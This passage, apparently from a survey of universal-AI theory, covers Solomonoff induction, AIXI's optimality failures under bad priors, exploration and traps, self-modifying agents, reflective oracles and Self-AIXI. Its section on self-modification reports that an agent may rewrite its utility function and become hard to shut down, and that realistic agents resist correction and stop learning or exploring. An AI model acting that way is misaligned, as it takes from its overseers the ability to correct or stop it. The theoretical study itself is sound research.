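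One intermediate case is a coin that lands heads with a probability whose digits no program can compute. No program describes the coin exactly, but some come as close as one likes. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove an upper bound for independent data from statistical models with continuous parameters. For the coin, the bound implies that encoding $n$ tosses with Solomonoff's prior takes at most about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ more bits, plus a constant, than encoding them with the true probability. For a million tosses, the logarithmic term is only about 10 bits.

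The analysis can also avoid assuming a true distribution. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls that assumption weak both philosophically and practically. It prefers a bound that holds for every individual sequence and compares the universal predictor with a rival. The size of the bound depends on how much information the rival has about the sequence.

The choice of programming language affects all these bounds through the weights, but only by a constant. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that

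$$c\, M_U(x) \;\leq\; M_V(x) \;\leq\; C\, M_U(x)$$

for every string $x$. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in the field therefore regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and prove only theorems that hold for all of them. The constants may be enormous, though. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, points out that a sufficiently poor machine makes the error bound as large as one likes. But it remains finite, and a predictor that runs for long enough outgrows even a very bad prior.

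### Learning the value of one's own behaviour

Something similar holds for agents. Fix a policy $\pi$. Together with the true environment it determines how probable each history is, and together with the mixture it determines what the agent believes about this. The mixture again gives every history at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability. It follows that the two distributions merge: after a long enough history, they give nearly the same probability to every event in the future, however remote. The value of a policy, as a fraction of the attainable value, is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so the agent's estimate of it can be no further off than these probabilities are. Leike concludes that, with probability 1,

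$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

on the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$.

AIXI therefore learns how much reward its own behaviour brings. This is on-policy learning, and it does not extend to policies the agent does not follow. The earlier box, with a safe 0.6 on the left and a 20% gamble on the right, shows the difference. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the agent never tries the right lever. Its estimate of the value of staying on the left, 3, is exactly correct. But if the right lever would have paid all along, it is worth 5, and after a thousand rounds the agent still gives this possibility a probability of 0.2, because none of the thousand percepts is evidence about the right lever.

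### Where AIXI is optimal

By definition, AIXI maximizes expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Genewein and colleagues call this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. Any Bayesian agent is optimal in this sense under its own prior, however odd, so the claim is weaker than it may seem.

Hutter also proved a result that does not depend on the weights. If some policy's value converges to the best possible value in every environment in a class, then under the theorem's conditions the Bayesian agent's value does too. Leike describes this theorem as a source of great confusion, because Hutter's 2005 book does not say clearly on which histories the values have to converge. If a separate policy does the exploring, the theorem shows only that the Bayesian agent would act well after that policy's histories. The theorem shows that the agent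 does well on its own only if the condition holds on the histories the agent itself produces.

The best-known class where this works is the ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments the latest percept contains everything relevant to the next decision, and the agent can always get from any situation to any other. The discounting also has to make the agent look further and further ahead. For example, in the choice between the safe lever and the gamble, an agent with a constant $\gamma$ of 0.8 never tries the gamble, while an agent with weights of $1/t^2$ tries it in round 11. The agent benefits from postponing the trial only while the next round's weight is less than 5/6 of the present one's, and $(t/(t+1))^2$ first exceeds 5/6 at $t = 11$.

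### The "good enough" effect

The class of all computable environments is not of this kind. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in this class, so its value does not always converge to the best possible value. The proof, as Leike presents it, starts from an environment $\mu$ with two actions. Action $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2. Action $\alpha$ begins a detour that gives no reward. A detour that begins at step $t$ takes up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the discounted future, so later detours are longer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a detour that begins at step 1,000 lasts 66 steps.

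Suppose AIXI began such detours infinitely often. At the start of each one, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$ of the attainable value, so by on-policy convergence its estimate of that value must also approach zero. But the weight of $\mu$ has never fallen below $w_\mu$, because $\mu$ has predicted every percept correctly, so choosing $\beta$ forever has an expected value of at least $w_\mu/2$. Since AIXI maximises expected value, it cannot keep choosing detours that it expects to be worth less. So there is a last detour, after which AIXI takes $\beta$ forever.

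We can now change the environment so that $\alpha$ pays 1 in every round from some point after that last detour. The changed environment is still computable, and AIXI receives the same percepts in it as before, so it behaves the same. It collects 1/2 per round forever when it could have had 1. Orseau named this the good enough effect, because the agent eventually decides that its present strategy is good enough that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

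This test may be too hard, since Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy has a value that converges to the best possible in every computable environment. Some agents pass a weaker test, which requires only that the average loss over time go to zero. AIXI fails this one too, because it loses 1/2 in every round after the change.

### The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior

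Orseau starts with a prior and finds an environment in which it leads to bad behaviour, whereas Leike and Hutter start with a kind of bad behaviour and construct a universal prior that leads to it.

Their indifference prior is for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. They take an ordinary universal machine and add a scrambler. The new machine reads the first $m$ bits of its program as a key. If the $t$-th bit of the key is 1, it swaps the agent's $t$-th action for the other one, and then it runs the rest of the program as usual. It can still run every program, since a key of $m$ zeros switches the scrambler off. All keys have the same length and therefore the same weight. For every environment in which the left lever pays in round 1, there is an equally probable one in which the right lever does. In the resulting mixture, the percepts of the agent's whole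 life are independent of its actions. Every policy is optimal, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties. (The trick fails if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.)

The dogmatic prior is more disturbing, because it makes AIXI prefer one particular policy. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, say "always pull the left lever". Then define a punishing environment $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as the universal mixture $\xi$. From the first deviation on, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter mix the two:

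$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The new mixture $\xi'$ includes $\xi$, so it still gives every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight and is therefore a universal mixture. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two parts have raw weights of 0.5 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$ for the punishing environment and $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.09$ for the original mixture.

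While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their shares remain 0.91 and 0.09 after a million rounds.

At each step the agent compares obeying with deviating, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. Obeying is worth the same in both parts, namely what $\xi$ predicts for $\pi$. A deviation is worth 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the rest, so its value is at most

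$$\frac{1}{1.1}\times 0 + \frac{0.1}{1.1}\times 1 \approx 0.09.$$

Whenever the agent expects more than 0.1 from $\pi$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is therefore the only optimal one.

Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.2 in every round and the right lever gives 1. The agent's estimate for the left lever converges to 0.2, as on-policy learning guarantees. Because this exceeds 0.09, the agent stays on the left and forgoes 0.8 per round forever. A single pull of the right lever would rule out the punishing environment, but the agent never tries it because the pull seems far too risky under its prior.

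A bad prior causes a predictor to make only a finite number of errors, because each new symbol tests its prediction, but an agent can act in ways that avoid such tests. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task with a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted bit, and a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then receives an average reward of 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would get by guessing. If it maximized only the next reward, it would succeed, because a future punishment would not affect its choices.

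Leike's thesis adds a prior that disables AIXI*tl*, a computable approximation that Hutter proposed. AIXI*tl* searches through proofs up to a certain length and collects programs that provably never overestimate their own value. It then follows the program that outputs the highest value estimate. The machine that defines Leike's prior also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would print an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search finds nothing, and the machine computes the same things as an ordinary one. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* cannot verify any program and has no policy to follow.

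### Pareto optimality and Legg-Hutter intelligence

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whatever the prior. But Leike and Hutter showed that every other policy is too, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

Suppose some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that replays the percepts of this history whatever the agent does, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 forever otherwise. Here $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption. A program for this environment has to store only one history and one action, so the environment is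 computable even if $\pi$ is not. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including one that makes a robot drive in circles until its battery is empty.

Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of a policy by the value it achieves across all environments, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu(\epsilon) = V^\pi_\xi(\epsilon),$$

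where $\epsilon$ is the empty history. This is the value of $\pi$ in the universal mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score, as long as the score and the agent use the same machine.

With a different machine, AIXI may score close to zero. An environment can be defined that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and 1 forever if it starts with any other. If the new mixture gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and the original mixture a weight of 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter prove that one can also choose the machine so that doing nothing scores within any given margin of the maximum.

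Even on AIXI's own machine, an agent can get a high score without anything like general learning. Because of discounting, an agent that follows a table of AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps scores within $\gamma^k$ of AIXI. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 steps are enough to make the difference less than 0.01. Nobody can compute the table, but it is finite, and a very simple program could read from it.

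### Choosing the prior

Genewein and colleagues say the universal prior is not arbitrary, since algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. This is a good argument for giving shorter programs more weight, but it doesn't determine which language to measure their length in. Leike and Hutter's constructions use only the freedom to choose that language.

Nobody has managed to define which universal machines are natural, so the obvious remedy of admitting only those is unavailable. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by letting universal machines simulate one another at random and looking for a stable distribution over them, but he found that none exists. Requiring that the machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short translation programs still leaves the choice of reference machine open, as Leike and Hutter observe. A short translation in only one direction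 offers little protection. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only 4 extra bits to run programs for the original machine, while the translation in the other direction is longer because it has to contain the policy $\pi$.

Averaging over all universal machines replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights. Young (2026) studies a predictor that gives each universal machine a weight and mixes their Solomonoff priors. He proves that the result is always the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, and that every Solomonoff prior arises in this way, so averaging leaves the set of candidate priors unchanged.

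For prediction, Young's version has the advantage that it can learn its weights from a dataset. Its total excess error on the data, compared with the distribution that generated them, is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is the weight it gives to the generating machine, so the average excess error per item goes to zero as the dataset grows. For an agent, it would matter which actions produced the data. Records of somebody pulling the right lever and surviving would correct the dogmatic prior at once. A million records of an agent that always pulled the left lever would not change it, because they fit the punishing environment as well as they fit the truth.

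### Adding exploration

Most fixes therefore leave the prior unchanged and make the agent explore more. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which forces the agent to start collecting rewards early, when it still knows little and relies on its prior.

An agent has to explore more than once. For example, a corridor may end in a door that opens at some unknown step or never, and the agent has to walk the whole corridor, without reward, to see whether the door is open. A door that is closed now may still open later, so an agent that is to do well in all such environments has to keep coming back, and each visit must last long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. Four kinds of agent explore more than AIXI does in this way.

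- **Knowledge-seeking agents**, which Orseau introduced, ignore reward and maximise what they learn. One version seeks percepts that it finds hard to predict, and random noise easily captivates it. A better version maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which environment is true. It also learns off-policy, so it finds out the value of policies it does not follow.
- **BayesExp**, by Lattimore, combines this with AIXI. If it could still learn more than a certain threshold, it follows the knowledge-seeking policy for a while, and otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold falls towards zero over time. Its average loss goes to zero on any universal machine, as long as the agent's horizon does not grow too fast.
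- **Thompson sampling** draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and draws again. Leike proves that its value converges to the best possible value. It escapes Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility result because it acts at random. With the dogmatic prior above, one draw in eleven comes from the original mixture, and sooner or later such a draw makes the agent pull the right lever.
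- **Optimistic agents**, which Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied, act on the most favourable hypothesis that their experience has not yet ruled out.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* presents AIQI, an agent that predicts the total reward following each action without a model of the environment. If AIQI's prior gives some weight to the truth, its value eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The same methods yield a result of this kind for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own actions.

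### Traps

All this exploration is risky where an action can do irreversible harm. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. The right lever either gives a reward of 1 in every round, with probability 0.01, or breaks the box, after which no lever ever gives a reward again. AIXI stays on the left, because 0.5 per round is far more than the 0.01 it expects from the right.

An optimistic agent pulls the right lever immediately. BayesExp pulls it once its threshold falls below 0.08 bits, the expected information from one pull. A Thompson sampler has a 1 in 100 chance of pulling it at each draw, so the probability that it has pulled the lever within 500 draws is more than 99%. Pulling the lever breaks the box in 99 cases out of 100.

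No method of exploration could avoid this and still be asymptotically optimal in both environments. In the environment where the right lever leads to more reward, the agent must eventually try it or lose 0.5 per round forever. Until the first pull, the two environments produce the same percepts, so an agent that tries the lever in one also tries it in the other.

Asymptotic optimality does not count breaking the box as a failure. It compares the agent with the best policy from the present moment on, and once the box is broken, even the best policy earns nothing. Leike and Hutter remark that an agent can meet the criterion by walking into a trap, and that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very probably dangerous or would lose a great deal of reward.

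A stricter criterion is regret, the difference between the agent's total reward and that of the policy that would have been best from the beginning. Ideally, regret grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. This is impossible in general in environments with traps. Leike shows that asymptotically optimal agents achieve it if they can always recover from their mistakes and the discounting meets some minor conditions. Thompson sampling therefore has low regret under these conditions. But the assumption that every mistake is reversible is strong, and it fails for a robot near a cliff, for example.

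AIXI's caution about the right lever is sensible if the 0.99 is well founded. The dogmatic agent makes the same calculation about a punishment that does not exist, and neither agent will ever make the observation that could show whether its punishment is real. Leike and Hutter leave open which criterion of optimality a generally intelligent agent should meet.

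## What happens when the agent is part of the world it acts on?

A robot with hands can open its own casing, and a program with access to a computer may come across its own source code. Either could then change itself, a possibility that AIXI, as a dualistic agent, cannot represent. Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter asked in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* what an optimal agent does when its actions can also change the agent.

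### Actions that rewrite the agent

In symbols, each action in their model is a pair $a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$: a world action for the environment and the policy that will choose the next action. That policy then chooses a world action and a successor of its own. If the second part is a utility function $u_{t+1}$ instead, the agent's next policy is whichever one is best by that function. (Strictly speaking, the action contains only a name for the next policy, such as the text of a program. There are more policies than names, so some policies cannot be chosen.)

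Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here. A policy gives an action for every history, so an agent that plays differently after a thousand lost games may still be following its original policy. A robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code modifies itself, as does a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The model exaggerates these powers by letting the agent make any change at any step. The exaggeration is useful for a safety result, because an agent that declines harmful changes when every change is available will also decline them when few are.

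The notation $\check h$ means the history $h$ with the self-modifications removed, so that only world actions and percepts remain. A function is modification-independent if it has the same value for any two histories with the same $\check h$. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's belief and every utility function are modification-independent. The assumption excludes, for example, an opponent who reads the agent's program and plays accordingly. It also means that the utility function cannot penalize self-modification itself. One reason to accept this restriction is that some self-modifications are useful, such as one that makes the program faster without changing its behaviour, and it would be hard to write a utility function that permits only the useful ones.

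### The chess player

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface, and its utility function is the reward it receives for winning. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces this function with one that returns 1 for every history. Whether an optimal agent uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. One way is

$$Q_t(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{e_t}\big[\, u_t(\check h_{1:t}) + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h_{1:t}) \,\big].$$

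Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it maximises value as scored by its present utility function $u_t$ over the whole future, and expects the policy $\pi_{t+1}$, which its action installs, to choose its next actions. An ignorant agent also uses $u_t$, but it calculates as though its present policy $\pi$ would keep choosing its actions whatever policy it installs. A hedonistic agent makes the same mistake about its policy, and it also scores each step with $u_{t+1}$, the utility function it will have by then, instead of $u_t$.

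In the example, let each step be a whole game, with a reward of 1 for a win and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent wins 60% of its games when it tries. Under the new utility function all moves are equally good, so suppose that the agent then plays at random and wins 5%. It can still try to win the game during which it submits the command.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its future actions to come from | Value of keeping the old function | Value of switching |
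|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it installs | 6 | 1.05 |

The hedonistic agent switches because the new function gives it the full attainable value of 10 whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues note that, by the same proof, a variant that correctly predicts its future policy would also switch, since a function that returns 1 for everything also returns 1 for lost games. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about continuing to run so that the perfect scores keep coming, and it may be hard to shut down. Alternatively, it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. The paper leaves open which conditions lead to which outcome.

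The ignorant agent is indifferent to submitting the command because it assumes the command has no effect on how it plays, so it expects to win 60% of its games either way. If it submits the command, it expects a value of 6, but its actual value by the original function is 1.05. Agents built on a dualistic model like AIXI's are typically ignorant in this sense.

The realistic agent values switching at $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 1.05$. It foresees that its successor will not try to win and judges this by a function that still counts wins, so it does not use the command. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be reached if the system's later versions pursue it too. The chess player shows that this argument holds only if the agent foresees what a change would do to its behaviour and judges the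 result by its present goal.

### Why realistic agents change themselves only harmlessly

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function on the histories that actually occur. The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy at step $t$ chooses optimally, and consider a possible successor that would act suboptimally after some percept $e'$. The agent could take the same world action but install its original policy instead. By modification-independence, the environment would respond in the same way, and the original policy would do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after $e'$. Since the agent's belief gives every percept positive probability, this successor has a strictly lower value, and an optimal policy does not choose it. The successor it does choose is therefore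 optimal at the next step, where the same argument applies.

A perfect optimiser rejects a bad successor even if the expected loss is tiny. If $e'$ has a probability of one in a million and the loss from bad play after it would be 5, the successor is worth $0.9 \times 5/1{,}000{,}000 = 0.0000045$ less than the original policy. An agent that optimises only approximately might still choose that successor, and Tětek and colleagues start their analysis from this possibility.

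The agent may still adopt a successor that would behave badly on histories it will never reach. It may also change itself any number of times, as long as it loses nothing by doing so.

Bill Hibbard had proved a related result in 2012, that some optimal policy never modifies itself. He assumed that the agent changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. In the chess example, Hibbard's result holds even for the ignorant agent, since leaving the command alone is optimal for it. But submitting the command is also optimal, and Hibbard's result doesn't rule out the agent choosing to do so. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies of a realistic agent are harmless, however it breaks ties, which is more useful to a designer who wants to know that nothing can go wrong.

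In this theorem, "harmless" means only that a change doesn't reduce performance as measured by the agent's own beliefs. Suppose a chess-playing agent believes, whatever it observes, that a certain opening loses 99 games in 100. If it rates another opening higher, it can install a policy that never plays the first one, and by its own calculation it loses nothing. If the first opening actually wins most games, the change is harmful but still counts as harmless under the theorem. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well by this measure, since they maximise the quantity that defines good performance.

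The theorem also implies that a realistic agent will preserve its original utility function even if it was a bad one, so the agent resists correction. If the designers meant the agent to learn its utility function gradually, it will prefer to modify itself to stop learning. For the same reason, it may abandon the exploration methods that help AIXI overcome a bad prior. Thompson sampling, for example, usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent that starts out with it may modify itself to stop exploring.

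The agent also has to know which parts of its actions modify it. The rover, for example, would have to know in advance that the rock will damage its computer. Everitt and colleagues name this knowledge as the next assumption to relax, and ask for an agent that learns how its actions change it.

### Joint AIXI

An agent that learns about itself needs hypotheses about itself. AIXI has none, because its hypotheses treat actions as inputs. When Hutter introduced AIXI to a wider readership, he suggested that actions, too, could be treated as random variables drawn from the universal distribution. Wyeth and Hutter later analysed this approach in detail, having found that people generally assumed it would fail but that nobody seemed to have done such an analysis.

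Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's prior $M$ to the entire history, in which actions and percepts alternate. It predicts the next percept by

$$M(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{M(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{M(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

and plans optimally with these predictions. Each hypothesis is now a program that prints the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so taking an action shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it.

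This has odd effects on choice. Suppose the agent considers two worlds equally likely. In the generous world, both levers give a reward of 1, and the agent pulls the left one with probability 0.9. In the barren world, neither lever gives anything, and the agent pulls left with probability 0.1. The choice of lever makes no difference in either world, so an agent that updates only on percepts expects 0.5 from each. Joint AIXI calculates that pulling left would raise the weight of the generous world to 0.9 and pulling right would lower it to 0.1. It therefore pulls left, because that would be the better news. This way of choosing is evidential decision theory, while causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about. (The effect disappears after one round here, since the first reward shows which world the agent is in.)

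A more basic problem is that joint AIXI may fail to learn a very simple environment in which the actions are 0 and 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action just taken. AIXI does learn this environment, because it is among AIXI's hypotheses.

Joint AIXI has no such hypothesis, because "the percept copies the action" does not specify how likely each action is. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that there is a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, but $M$'s probability for the even bits does not converge to 1. They use $M$'s predictions to choose the odd bits, so no program can print the sequence. If the odd bits are actions and the even bits are rewards, joint AIXI infinitely often gives the correct reward a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.7, ten such steps multiply its probability for the whole series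 of rewards by at most about 0.028, and in the long run that probability goes to zero.

Normalisation repairs part of this. It divides $M$'s probabilities for the next bit, which may add up to less than one, by their sum. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that the normalised predictor learns the copied bits, whatever the other bits are. So on the sequence on which $M$ fails, almost all the probability not given to the right bit must go to programs that stop printing, and very little to the wrong bit. For example, $M$ might give 0.7 to the right bit and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.299 for programs that stop. Normalisation turns the 0.7 into 0.7/0.701, or about 0.999. In effect, the unnormalised agent has learned the rule but still assigns substantial probability to the world ending.

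Wyeth and Hutter extend the repair to every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops producing percepts. Whether it also extends to environments that involve chance is an open question. They also describe a different mixture, which separates each joint hypothesis into an agent and an environment. This mixture gives weight to every environment that AIXI considers, so it learns the copying environment. However, it updates its weights on percepts alone, so the agent's actions no longer shift them.

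The failure is a worst case in which an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce a harmful sequence. Nobody has shown whether it behaves well or badly in the copying environment. Proving that it behaves well is hard because its policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them correctly describes its actions.

### Reflective oracles

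Giving every program an oracle for the halting problem does not put the agent among its own hypotheses, because an agent that weighs all programs with that oracle is still harder to compute than any of them. A stronger oracle leads to the same problem. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found an oracle that avoids it. Their oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle, and it may answer at random.

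A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program $T$, which has access to random bits and to the oracle itself, outputs 1 on input $\sigma$ with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If it equals $p$, the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

This freedom removes the usual paradox. A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 0.3, and then do the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, so yes was wrong. If it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so no was wrong. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and in that case the oracle may answer yes with any probability. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano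 proved that a single oracle can be consistent in this way for all programs.

A program may also run forever without producing an output. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may act as though the remaining 0.2 were split between the two outputs in any fixed proportion. The probabilities then add up to one, with the probability of a 1 anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this arbitrary split as a minor conceptual drawback, since it does not affect convergence when the true environment always produces its next percept.

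Reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor defined in 2015, considers all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can generate. The agent can also use the oracle to compute its own actions. Ties between actions make the exact AIXI hard to compute, but reflective AIXI can let the oracle's random answer break them. An environment that contains a reflective AIXI is therefore among those the agent considers. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate reflective AIXI ever more closely, which nobody has proved for the exact AIXI.

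This solves an old problem for games between several learners. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players of a repeated game eventually play almost a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Roughly, this means that each player starts by giving positive probability to what the others will actually do. Kalai and Lehrer knew of only small classes of strategies that met this condition, and later papers proved several impossibility results.

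Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a class of strategies that contains all computable strategies and the best replies to beliefs over the class itself. Their players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in known repeated games. When the game is also unknown, players that use Thompson sampling still converge to one. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that randomised equilibria arise, since a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, any player who never randomises can be outguessed. The oracle answers ties at random, which can supply the randomness the game requires. However, all players must consult the same oracle, so the model assumes that they share a source of consistent predictions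 about one another.

Reflective oracles also remove joint AIXI's difficulty with copied bits. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a computable rule that fixes the probabilities of some bits and leaves the others open. The idea is to complete the rule with the predictor's own forecasts: the new hypothesis follows the rule wherever it applies and elsewhere gives each bit the probability that the reflective predictor gives it. An ordinary Solomonoff predictor could not rely on this hypothesis, because its forecasts lie outside the reach of its own class. The reflective predictor's forecasts lie inside, so the completed hypothesis has positive weight. On the bits that the rule leaves open, the two make identical predictions and neither gains on the other. Only the bits under the rule can tell them apart, and there the predictor's total expected squared error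 is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(K + C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest description of the rule and $C$ is a constant. If $K + C$ is 100 bits, the total is at most 34.7, even over an infinite sequence and however strange the open bits are. The bound also covers rules that involve chance, for which the ordinary normalised predictor's behaviour is unknown. Kusum proves this only for prediction. If the open bits are actions and the rule is a computable environment, it follows that a reflective version of joint AIXI would learn to predict the percepts that follow the actions it takes, but not that it would choose those actions well.

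Wyeth and Hutter find it unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, because the agent still has unlimited time to think. A real machine can benefit from modifying its program to run faster, but an agent whose calculations take no time gains nothing from this.

### Self-AIXI

An agent can also use predictions of its own behaviour to reduce its planning. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following. At each step it estimates how much reward each action would bring if it afterwards behaved as the second mixture predicts, then takes the best action without searching through all future plans.

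These one-step improvements can build on each other. At first the agent improves on whatever actions the self-model predicts. Once the self-model has learned to predict the improved actions, the agent improves on those, so it in effect looks two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Catt and colleagues argued that the agent converges to AIXI.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent's real policy is among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues did not prove that a suitable class of policies exists. Wyeth and colleagues have since constructed one with reflective oracles, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports a similar result.

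A further assumption is harder to justify. Consider a game with two moves, ignoring everything after it. The agent can stop at once for a reward of 0.6, or go on to a second move, where button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives 0. An agent that plans ahead goes on and presses A. Suppose Self-AIXI's self-model gives A and B equal probability. The agent then values going on at 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so it stops. If it ever reached the second move, it would press A, and the self-model would learn from this. But if the game repeats, the agent may stop every time and never get the evidence that would correct its self-model.

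Catt and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring, roughly, that the self-model not be much further from optimal after an unusual action than after the agent's usual actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that Solomonoff mixtures do not satisfy this condition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* also judges the original assumptions to be unjustified, and instead makes Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent in the example goes on by chance in 5% of games and then presses A 95% of the time. Once the self-model has learned this, going on is worth 0.95 and the agent no longer settles for 0.6. Alternatively, the agent can plan further and further ahead as it ages, which makes the condition unnecessary but gives up the reduction in planning.

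Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so in this respect it is still a dualistic agent despite having a self-model. It learns about its policy only from its actions and about the environment only from its percepts. It could therefore meet a perfect copy of itself and learn nothing about the copy from its own choices.

### An agent made of bits

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went to the other extreme in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They describe several degrees of embedding. In the most complete one, a program computes the universe, and the agent is only a set of bits on that program's tape. The environment can then change the agent, which Everitt and colleagues' model does not allow. A weight that falls on the robot's computer would change the agent's bits by the same rules that govern everything else. The agent has no outside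 processor, so its thinking has to be part of the universe's computation.

This model idealises the agent's position less than any other discussed here. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture all the problems of embedding, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. AIXI's guarantees all come from its definition, which requires it to weigh hypotheses in a certain way and then maximise expected reward. A set of bits on a tape does not have to do either, so much less can be proved about it.

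### Agents that share their universe with copies

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes embedded Bayesian agents whose hypotheses are about whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. These agents resemble joint AIXI, but their class of universes also includes universes that contain such agents. If the agent gives positive weight to the true universe, with itself inside it, its predictions of its own actions and of everyone else's converge to the truth.

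To choose an action, the agent compares the percepts it would expect after each possible action. It can do this only if it first gives every action a positive probability. If it were certain that it would never pull a particular lever, its expectation of what would follow from pulling that lever would be undefined.

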